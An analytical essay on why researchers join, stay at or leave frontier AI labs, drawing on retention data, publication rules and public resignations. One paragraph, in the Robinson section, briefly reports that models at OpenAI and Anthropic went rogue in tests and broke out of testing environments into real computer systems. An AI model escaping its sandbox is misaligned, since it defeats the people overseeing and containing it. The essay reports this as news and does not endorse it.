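Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic's staff were staying even though the company would not match Meta's offers. Career data from two firms can partly test his claim. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measured how long people stay at the main labs, and Zeki Data, a British data company, counted how many join and leave. Both firms cited research culture as part of the explanation for their figures, but neither measured it.

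### How many people stay for two years

SignalFire (2025) calculated each company's retention rate as the share of employees who were still there at the end of their second year, among those who had joined at least two years earlier. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the joining dates as 2021 to early 2023.

| Company | Still there after two years |
|---|---|
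| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% |

The data came from profiles on LinkedIn, which doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately. The Meta figure therefore covers staff in all roles, including sales and recruiting, and includes many people the company laid off in late 2022 and 2023.

The difference of two percentage points between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. If each rate is based on about 200 people, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, or even one of six or seven points. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance.

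Anthropic and DeepMind also had different cultures in those years. Anthropic asked for commitment to a mission and withheld its work on capabilities. DeepMind was one of the world's most prolific publishers, producing 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, according to figures reported by Sifted, a European technology news site. Staff stayed at both labs, so the ranking does not show that either openness or mission is better for retention.

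DeepMind's contracts may have helped its retention. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reported that the lab barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months after they left, while paying their salaries. Having to spend up to a year out of the field could deter people from resigning. Someone on paid leave may also still list DeepMind as their employer, which would hide their departure.

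SignalFire's rates cover all employees, not just researchers. In a later report, SignalFire (2026) found that human resources and recruiting alone made up 9.2% of staff at six frontier labs. The firm also warns that people write their own profiles and may leave dates out.

SignalFire credited Anthropic's retention record to autonomy, flexible work and a lack of office politics over job titles, but did not test this explanation. Its *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) compared the open-source activity of more than 20 technology companies with how long their engineers stayed. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.27), which could easily be chance with so few companies. Companies active in open source did attract stronger engineers by SignalFire's own ranking, but this result is partly circular if the ranking gives engineers credit for open-source work. Releasing software also differs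 from letting researchers publish their findings.

### How an eight-to-one flow can arise

SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Yet DeepMind and Anthropic kept almost the same share of their staff.

These findings are compatible, because a large lab has more people who can leave and a growing lab has more jobs to fill. Suppose two labs, one with 2,000 staff and the other with 500, are equally pleasant places to work. In a year, 10% of staff leave each lab, while the large lab grows by 10% and the small one by 150%. Counting replacements for leavers, the large lab has 400 openings and the small one has 800. If leavers take open jobs without preferring either lab, they are twice as likely to end up at the small one.

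| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 2,000 | 500 |
| Leavers | 200 | 50 |
| Extra posts from growth | 200 | 750 |
| Total openings | 400 | 800 |
| Chance that a leaver from the other lab takes a job here | 20% | 40% |
| Leavers who go to the other lab | 80 | 10 |

Eighty people move to the small lab and ten to the large one. Size accounts for a factor of four in this eightfold difference, and openings for a factor of two.

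SignalFire acknowledged part of this, calling Anthropic the "hot new startup" and noting that DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team. Its phrase "8 times more likely" suggests that it compared each person's chance of moving, which would already account for team size. But SignalFire mentioned DeepMind's larger team as a factor, so it may have compared raw numbers of people instead. In the example, dividing by headcount reduces the ratio to two to one.

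A lab's growth also depends partly on its culture, because it can fill 800 posts only if enough good people want them, and its mission may be one reason they do. The example therefore shows that a lopsided flow of staff is poor evidence of Anthropic's special appeal, but it doesn't rule that appeal out. A fair test would compare the flow with the number of moves expected from each lab's size and openings.

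### People joining and leaving since 2023

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a newer Zeki analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering jobs at ten companies, compiled from public information in August 2026. The analysis left out managers and executives, so it may not count some of the best-known departures.

Zeki's main measure is the number of people who join for each one who leaves. In 2025, SignalFire published a similar ratio for engineers, summarised in OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*.

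| Company | Zeki: researchers and advanced engineers | SignalFire: engineers, year to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 2.18 |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 2.07 |
| Google | About 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) | 1.17 (whole company) |

Both firms rank the companies in the same order, but their figures for Anthropic's hires per departure, 22 and 2.68, differ eightfold. Different job categories and dates are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Zeki also estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year since 2022. A team of 100 growing at that rate must hire 152 more people than it loses in a year. About 7 people would leave in that year at the higher ratio and about 90 at the lower one. Losing 90 is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's finding that 80% stay for two years. Either Anthropic's engineering team grew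 far more slowly than Zeki's average, or one of the firms is miscounting people who join or leave.

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean that more people left, because slower hiring can produce the same fall. A lab that hires 240 people in a quarter and loses 20 has a ratio of 12. If it later hires only 40 and still loses 20, the ratio drops to 2.

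The starting point may also be unusual, because Google merged its Google Brain group into DeepMind in April 2023, and Brain researchers who then changed the employer on their profiles could look like new recruits. Zeki compiled its data only about halfway through the last quarter, and people often update their profiles late.

In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%. DeepMind could still have hired as many people in the second period as in the first, if total hiring grew about 2.6-fold. Zeki names Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI as the main beneficiaries. Mistral's gains give some support to the idea that openness attracts people, since it releases many of its models for anyone to download, but it also offered recruits shares in a young European company.

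Two other figures in Nolan's report sound worse for DeepMind than they are:

- Specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers over twelve months and 15.6% of joiners. Zeki called this a net loss. But if two people join for each one who leaves, 100 leavers include 19 such specialists and 200 joiners include 31. The specialists' share of the staff may be falling while their number rises.
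- Of the 29 authors of the 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, 13 have left. That is about 11% a year, roughly the same rate as SignalFire's figure of 78% over two years implies for the lab as a whole.

DeepMind's technical staff also grew by 27% a year from 2022, slightly faster than the sector's 23%. In June 2026 Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, said that the lab won its "fair share of the top talent", according to Semafor's *DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*. The figures are consistent with his claim, but they also show that DeepMind has lost its dominance in Europe, where ambitious researchers once had few comparable places to go.

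### DeepMind's publication rules

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's decline coincided with stricter rules on publishing, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The *Financial Times* first reported the rules in April 2025, drawing on seven current and former research scientists, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the account. DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on publishing "strategic" papers on generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication.

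Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release two kinds of paper: those with ideas competitors could use, and those that made its Gemini models look bad beside others. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said DeepMind had held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Fear of being copied is a weaker explanation for that restriction. One current researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the "transformer" paper, the 2017 Google publication that introduced the design behind today's language models.

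DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere. According to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides Google DeepMind Reportedly Slows Research Publications to Sharpen Competitive Edge*, it also argued that deciding early what researchers could publish saved them wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both sides could be right, since a lab can release hundreds of papers and still withhold the few that its researchers most want to publish.

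### Did the rules drive people away?

Some researchers probably left because of the rules, which ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reported were a direct reason for some departures. It is much less clear that the rules explain the change in Zeki's figures.

DeepMind's ratio was 12 in the second quarter of 2023, and Google had started to share less research by May of that year, according to a report carried by Slashdot (2023). If secrecy increased gradually over two years, no single date separates an open period from a restricted one. The two endpoints of Zeki's series also don't show how much of the fall came before the stricter rules.

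People who left DeepMind mostly didn't move to more open labs. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also withhold research. Meta is harder to classify because its FAIR lab has a long record of open research, but the company's recruiting drive was for a separate superintelligence group.

Even so, the rules could have pushed people towards closed labs. Suppose a DeepMind researcher earns $700,000, values the freedom to publish at $200,000 a year and has an offer of $800,000 from a closed lab. They stay as long as DeepMind lets them publish. If it stops, they can't publish at either lab, so they have no reason to turn down the extra $100,000. Leavers' moves to closed labs are therefore evidence that they weren't looking for openness, but the rules may still have removed a reason to stay.

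The same years brought other changes that could have had the same effect:

- DeepMind turned towards products. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". When Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily control in August 2026, he described Gemini as his primary focus, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported.
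- Competitors offered large sums in cash, and some staff wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock-market listing.
- DeepMind's position in the race worsened. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time.
- A few people resigned over Google's defence contracts.

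Alongside the Zeki data, Nolan interviewed five current and former employees, who blamed departures on poaching, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale and competitors' shares, but did not mention publication. Five people are a small sample, though they could easily have brought it up.

The shift toward products seems to be the better-supported cultural explanation, and it may also have led to the publication rules. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former researcher as saying that DeepMind now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out". Researchers who wanted to do open-ended science may have minded losing their choice of project more than a six-month delay to a paper.

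Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 offers a possible test of how much its shares attracted recruits, since new staff can no longer get them before the listing. If moves from DeepMind to Anthropic now fall sharply while both labs' publication rules stay the same, the shares were probably a large part of the attraction.

### What Meta's money bought

In 2025 Meta offered one researcher a reported $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*), and Mark Zuckerberg often approached recruits himself. Pay on this scale clearly attracted people, since Meta became the second most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. But several of the most sought-after recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported in July 2026.

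Paying out stock sooner makes a job offer more attractive, but it also reduces how much a recruit gives up by leaving. If a recruit receives $40 million in stock in equal parts over four years, leaving after one year means giving up $30 million. If half the stock arrives in the first year, the recruit gives up only $20 million. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report that Google and Meta offered faster schedules of this kind, and that some recruits could turn stock into cash within months.

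Meta's overall figures can't show how well the drive worked. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) noted that two engineers joined the company for each one who left, but that ratio covers its whole engineering workforce, and a small elite group barely affects it.

Openness also failed to keep most of the researchers behind Llama, the language model that Meta shared with outside researchers in 2023. TechRepublic noted in 2025 that only 3 of the 14 people credited on the Llama paper were still at the company. They had published their work and helped make it famous, which probably brought them better offers. Shvadron's finding that companies keep more researchers when outsiders build on their papers may not hold when competitors are this eager to hire.

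To keep its staff, OpenAI offered retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees receive their stock sooner, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Such bonuses, like shares, can keep employees at a lab after they stop believing in its mission.

### Why Thinking Machines lost its founders

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised about $2 billion for her start-up Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion. Within about a year, four of its co-founders had left. Andrew Tulloch, who had hesitated to join OpenAI in 2016 because it meant a pay cut, went to Meta in late 2025. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with Sam Schoenholz from the founding team. The two companies disagreed about the circumstances of Zoph's departure. Lilian Weng left in summer 2026, saying that being a co-founder had taken a toll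 on her health, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI soon afterwards.

The company had published research papers and blog posts on training methods, so a ban on publishing is unlikely to explain the departures. Kahn and Goldman suggest that it couldn't match the cash larger companies paid, and that its shares, though potentially worth billions, were riskier than those of a lab close to going public. They add that it may have struggled to get enough computing power. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with its staff said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", but also described frustration about unclear product plans.

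Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz went to work under OpenAI's head of products rather than its head of research. If they chose this, they wanted to be closer to products, while some of the people who left DeepMind wanted to get away from product work. A turn to products could therefore make a lab less attractive to some researchers and more attractive to others, changing who works there but not how many.

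Researchers told Axios that besides pay they cared about computing power, influence over what their lab builds and the freedom to follow their preferred technical approach. Anthropic can offer a great deal of computing power and, by November 2026, had the most valuable new shares in the industry. According to Axios, Amodei has worried that recruits are coming for the money and not the mission. If he is right, Anthropic's ratio of 22 partly measures its financial success, and the lab will have to rely more on its culture to attract and keep staff when the shares stop rising.

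### Isolating the effect of a publication rule

A better study of DeepMind's rules would use the fact that the embargo covered strategic papers on generative AI. It would follow named researchers and compare the share who left each quarter before and after the rules, separately for generative AI and for fields such as robotics. Competitors wanted generative-AI specialists more than most, so the study would also need a second lab whose rules did not change. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

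| | Leaving each quarter, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, generative AI | 2% | 5% | +3 |
| DeepMind, other fields | 2% | 3% | +1 |
| Second lab, generative AI | 3% | 4.5% | +1.5 |
| Second lab, other fields | 2% | 2.5% | +0.5 |

At DeepMind, departures in generative AI rose by 2 percentage points more than in other fields. At the second lab they rose by 1 point more, which reflects the general demand for such people. The estimated effect is the difference:

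(3 − 1) − (1.5 − 0.5) = 1 percentage point a quarter

This calculation adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences. It removes the effects of pressures across all of DeepMind, such as doubts about its leadership. It also removes the effect of competitors' demand for generative-AI staff, if that demand was equally strong for staff at both labs. It does not remove the effect of DeepMind's turn to products, which affected the same generative-AI researchers most.

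Separating the two would require comparing researchers within those teams. Some must have had a strategic paper cleared in the weeks before the embargo began, while colleagues on similar projects finished shortly after it. Both groups worked on Gemini, received similar offers and had the same managers. If the second group left sooner, the delay would be the likely cause, though the comparison would miss anyone who resigned because they objected to the rules in principle.

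Only DeepMind has the submission dates for such a study. It also knows when each person resigned, whereas a public profile may not show the change until the paid leave ends, up to a year later. To measure the effect on recruitment, DeepMind could check whether candidates with many papers became less likely to accept its offers than candidates with few.

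## Resignations, protests and interviews with researchers

Career records show that a researcher left DeepMind for Anthropic, but only the researcher can say why. Many researchers have explained their decisions in interviews, resignation letters and petitions. These accounts are the most direct evidence of motive, though people who have just made a hard decision tend to explain it in the way that reflects best on them.

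### Twelve interviews from 2016

For *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, Work (2016) interviewed 12 researchers at universities and companies in the United States, Canada and Britain for about half an hour each. Researchers in both settings gave freedom as a main reason for choosing where to work, but they meant different things by it. One felt less pressure on the direction of their research in industry than at a university, where they always needed another paper for the next grant application. Another was returning to a university because their company had started serving outside clients and its research had become short-term. A third, whose company had laid off a whole group of star researchers, now had far less money but decided alone how to spend it. A survey that asks researchers only how much they value "freedom" would not distinguish between these meanings.

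Publishing still mattered to all the interviewees who worked in industry, though some at start-ups accepted that it might have to wait. One interviewee chose their employer partly because they could keep telling outsiders about their work. Another warned that a lab could easily get a bad reputation by publishing too slowly. Interviewees also understood that companies let them publish to attract other researchers, the motive Ahmed later looked for in job advertisements.

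Many researchers said that their research had not fundamentally changed when they moved from a university to a company. This suggests sorting, since they seem to have found employers who wanted the research they already did. But researchers at start-ups said their work had become more applied. People who expected a company to change their research may also never have left their university.

Work found interviewees by asking each one to suggest others, so they may have been a circle of like-minded people, and the dissertation does not treat them as representative. It also leaves out their answers to questions about ethics and responsibility, so it can't show whether a mission attracted any of them. In 2016 researchers could often use a company's computing power and still publish, so few had to choose between the two.

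### Two disputes at the end of 2020

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors submitted a paper to a conference. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever-larger language models consumed a lot of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training text and could mislead people who mistook fluency for understanding. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a leaving date. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her.

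Jeff Dean told staff that the paper had reached internal review one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it omitted research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues objected that Google seldom enforced the two-week rule. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter, and two engineers resigned over the company's treatment of Timnit Gebru. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff, and the company promised to change how it reviewed research.

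Google was one of the world's most prolific publishers of AI research at the time, which would have suggested an open lab, but a researcher who criticised the company's own technology met a limit that most of her colleagues never tested. In the bargain that Gans and colleagues describe, disclosure costs a firm money because it helps competitors. The paper gave away no trade secret, so the likelier harm to Google was embarrassment, which a patent can't reduce.

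The same month, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with several colleagues to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. OpenAI said it supported the move. The group founded Anthropic in 2021, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that the company has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading labs. Amodei said in a 2024 podcast that he had not left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, although many people assumed he had. He thought it unproductive to keep arguing against someone else's vision and preferred to pursue his own with people he trusted.

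A group of people with similar views left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, so the two labs could grow further apart without anyone changing their mind. Founders' early descriptions of a lab's culture are a poor guide to what the lab becomes. The forecast about products, for example, was wrong, since Anthropic now competes with OpenAI in selling AI models.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then broke up the team.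 Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so he was still willing to work at a frontier lab.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. After the news site Vox revealed these agreements, Altman said they embarrassed him. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

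Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser who resigned from OpenAI in October 2024, is the clearest named case of someone leaving a frontier lab partly to publish. He wrote that some restrictions on publishing were reasonable in a company, but that they had become too much for him. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside industry. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025 for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Wired* reported that in his parting message he described a tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. An OpenAI executive told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them.

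Brundage and Cunningham both worked on AI's effects on society, a field in which readers may distrust anything a lab has approved. An engineer who finds a faster way to train models loses recognition if they can't publish it, but the method still works. Restrictions on publishing may therefore drive out policy researchers and economists sooner than engineers, and a lab could lose most of its independent-minded social scientists with little effect on its overall retention rate.

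### How commitment leads to protest

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people for a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. She found that OpenAI had written its charter, which sets out its mission, into its criteria for pay. Mid-level staff had to understand and internalise the charter, and more senior staff had to hold their colleagues accountable for upholding it. Employees of a lab that does this may later use its charter to condemn it.

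Suppose two employees each get an offer that pays $200,000 a year more. One doesn't care about the lab's mission and accepts. The other values working for the mission at $300,000 a year and stays. Then the lab does something that convinces the second employee it has betrayed the mission. Working there now feels like doing harm, and the employee would give up $300,000 a year to avoid that. They will leave even for a job that pays $250,000 less, and they have a reason to tell the public why. Someone who never cared about the mission wouldn't have this reason to leave.

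A mission-driven lab should therefore lose few people in ordinary times and several together after a dispute. Anthropic's high retention rate is consistent with strong commitment, but it doesn't rule out a later wave of departures. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a declining organisation can leave or complain, and that loyal members are more inclined to complain first because they want it to recover. On this view, some open protest is a sign that employees still care.

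Mrinank Sharma's resignation fits this account. Sharma, who had led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse, wrote to colleagues in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He was judging the company by values he thought it shared. But Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found almost no specifics in the letter, so outsiders can't tell which decisions Sharma had in mind.

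Opposing sides can also invoke the same mission. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, whose duty was to the mission, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of some 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and in it they accused the board of undermining the mission. Employees also stood to lose a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Both the money and their stated belief in the mission gave them reason to want Altman back, so it's impossible to tell from the letter which mattered more.

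### Coxon and Robinson

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on the initial training of Anthropic's models, resigned and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon considered their safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He believed his colleagues saw the dangers but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

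VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that some of those colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent AI. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune carried. According to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building.

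Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, although both were concerned about the danger of AI. They disagreed about whether someone with that concern can do more good inside a lab than outside it. A lab that screens applicants for concern about AI would have hired both of them.

Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Senior staff may know more about unreleased models, or people may grow more worried the longer they work there. Less worried people may also leave sooner, as Schneider's theory of attrition would predict. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to survey the same employees for several years, including those who leave.

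Critics say that such warnings are hype, meant to raise the companies' valuations and bring in regulation that favours them. That motive is implausible in Coxon's case. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

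David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, complained more directly about how the lab works. In an essay for *The Atlantic* that October, he argued that OpenAI's culture was broken. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he said the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wrote that OpenAI fixes problems after they appear, which guarantees periodic failures, and he thought the failures were growing as AI systems became more capable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working, so his criticism was of the culture, not the people. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

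Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during a test. But Anthropic disclosed that summer, within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, that its models had also broken out of a testing environment and got into real computer systems. If labs with such different cultures had the same kind of failure, the cause may be the technology or the race between the labs, which is closer to Coxon's explanation. One incident at each company is too little evidence to rule out a difference in how often such failures happen.

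Robinson also wrote that he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This does not show that turnover is high, because OpenAI has grown so fast that most of its staff would be newer than him even if nobody had left.

### Whether to leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon had already called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

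The effect of a resignation depends on the job and on who fills it next. If a lab can quickly hire an equally good replacement, the resignation hardly slows it down, and the new person may care less about safety. If it can't, losing someone like Coxon delays more capable models, while losing someone like Hubinger delays research on controlling them. Bengio's advice is therefore easier to defend for people who make models more capable than for those who work on safety. A safety researcher who leaves may also lose access to the models they most need to study. But a respected safety team can make a lab look more responsible than it is and help it recruit.

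Another argument for staying is that employees can influence the company. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they also helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. The company told Curi that it has a lot of internal debate, but that its policy depends on how quickly its technology is advancing.

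Executives had other reasons to change course, including a political backlash against AI, so it is hard to say how much the staff achieved. The staff's influence may also depend more on how hard they are to replace than on the lab's culture. Rivals offer the best researchers enormous sums, and one OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first to keep them.

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signers addressed the government instead of asking their own employers to stop, which fits the belief that no lab can safely slow down alone. Employees give up far less by signing a letter than by resigning, so the letter shows that concern is widespread but not how strong it is.

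At the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the trust it needs to keep its systems safe. Bot Mutiny, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, described them as safety researchers. Curi reads the firings as showing that OpenAI would not accept every kind of dissent. Without knowing what the three disclosed, an outsider can't say whether the company was punishing criticism or protecting secrets, but either could make colleagues more cautious about speaking.

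### People who stay silent

*The Washington Post* reported in November 2026 that some DeepMind employees have contracts that forbid them to criticise the company even after they leave. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) says that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the *Post* that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate people. Google said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that Google has begun to remove the clause from new contracts but has not updated the old ones.

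Such contracts make public resignations a misleading way to compare labs. Suppose 20 people leave each of two labs in a year because they object to its conduct. If half of them speak out at the lab that allows criticism, and one in ten at the other, the public hears from ten people at the first lab and two at the second. The first lab looks five times as troubled, although its staff are no unhappier. Coxon, Robinson and Leike all left OpenAI or Anthropic, and DeepMind's lack of an equally famous critic may partly reflect its contracts.

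Because Google changed only new contracts, researchers could estimate this effect by comparing how often people hired just before and just after the change criticise the company once they leave. They would have to wait several years for enough departures, and Google's promise not to enforce the clause may have weakened it for both groups.

Most people who leave a lab give no public reason, even when they are free to. Those who do probably hold unusually strong views, have savings or another job lined up, and expect an audience. Coxon's thread drew 169 million views within a week, 28 times as many as Leike's in 2024, though Leike had led a team and could describe how OpenAI treated it. Audience size depends on public anxiety about AI at the time, so it is a poor measure of how much a resignation reveals about a lab.

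People who never join are harder still to hear from. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), written with Bharat Chandar of Stanford, is a rare account by academics who decided against joining. They worry that society will lose the expertise to govern AI if too many professors and students move to the companies that build it. They also recognise that they are missing the chance to use models months ahead of those available to the public. They stayed away out of a sense of public duty, the same kind of motive that mission-driven labs appeal to when they recruit.

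### Shared belief and debate

When he left OpenAI, Brundage warned his colleagues that the company would not make the right decisions if it gave in to "groupthink". Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern about the wider AI safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied the community through its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. Many of the community's ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from the study of human extinction. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the same overlapping groups recruit newcomers, produce the research and spread its conclusions, so that moral conviction and claims to knowledge reinforce each other.

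If they are right, agreement within the community is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten researchers who all put the risk of catastrophe at 10% after reading the same essays give an outsider little more information than one would. A lab that recruits from the community may mistake its staff's agreement for independent confirmation. The study describes how such a culture sustains itself but does not compare the quality of the community's research with that of a less united group.

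Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the main concepts of AI safety, so some sceptics may have rejected arguments they had not studied. But people who find the subject unconvincing have little reason to learn its concepts, and the survey can't show whether the scepticism or the unfamiliarity came first.

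Defenders of strong shared belief also argue that it sustains work that markets neglect. When a company learns how to prevent an AI disaster, most of the benefit goes to others, including its competitors. Donors worried about AI risk paid for much of the early research on it, when few companies or public funders were interested. People who expect little recognition for such work may need a strong belief in it to keep going. This argument is weaker now that the frontier labs employ large safety teams and customers want reliable models, but it still holds for research that could delay a profitable launch.

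Labs without a shared ideology can also restrict debate. In 2020, Google tried to stop Gebru's paper even though it did not ask its researchers to share a view of AI's future. Ideologically committed organisations, meanwhile, sometimes publish results that don't suit them. METR, whose staff largely share the concern about rapid AI progress, published a trial in 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers had expected to be faster.

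The argument that followed Coxon's resignation supports both sides. Anthropic's employees disagreed in public about whether their company was acting responsibly, which few firms would tolerate from senior staff. But Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all accepted that AI could soon kill everyone, and argued only about what to do. People who share a belief may feel free to argue over strategy while none of them questions the belief itself. Checking whether that is true of Anthropic would require knowing how many applicants it hired who doubted that AI could soon kill everyone, and how many of them it later promoted.

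## Studies that follow researchers from universities into companies

Many of the researchers Work interviewed in 2016 said that their research had not fundamentally changed when they moved from a university to a company. But economists who used publication and job records to compare the output of tens of thousands of researchers before and after such moves found that people publish far less after joining a company. However, papers that researchers write with company colleagues tend to be cited more than those they write at a university.

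### Comparing people with themselves

Following researchers as they move is the best available way to separate an institution's effect on their output from its choice of staff, because their talent and training are much the same just before and just after the move.

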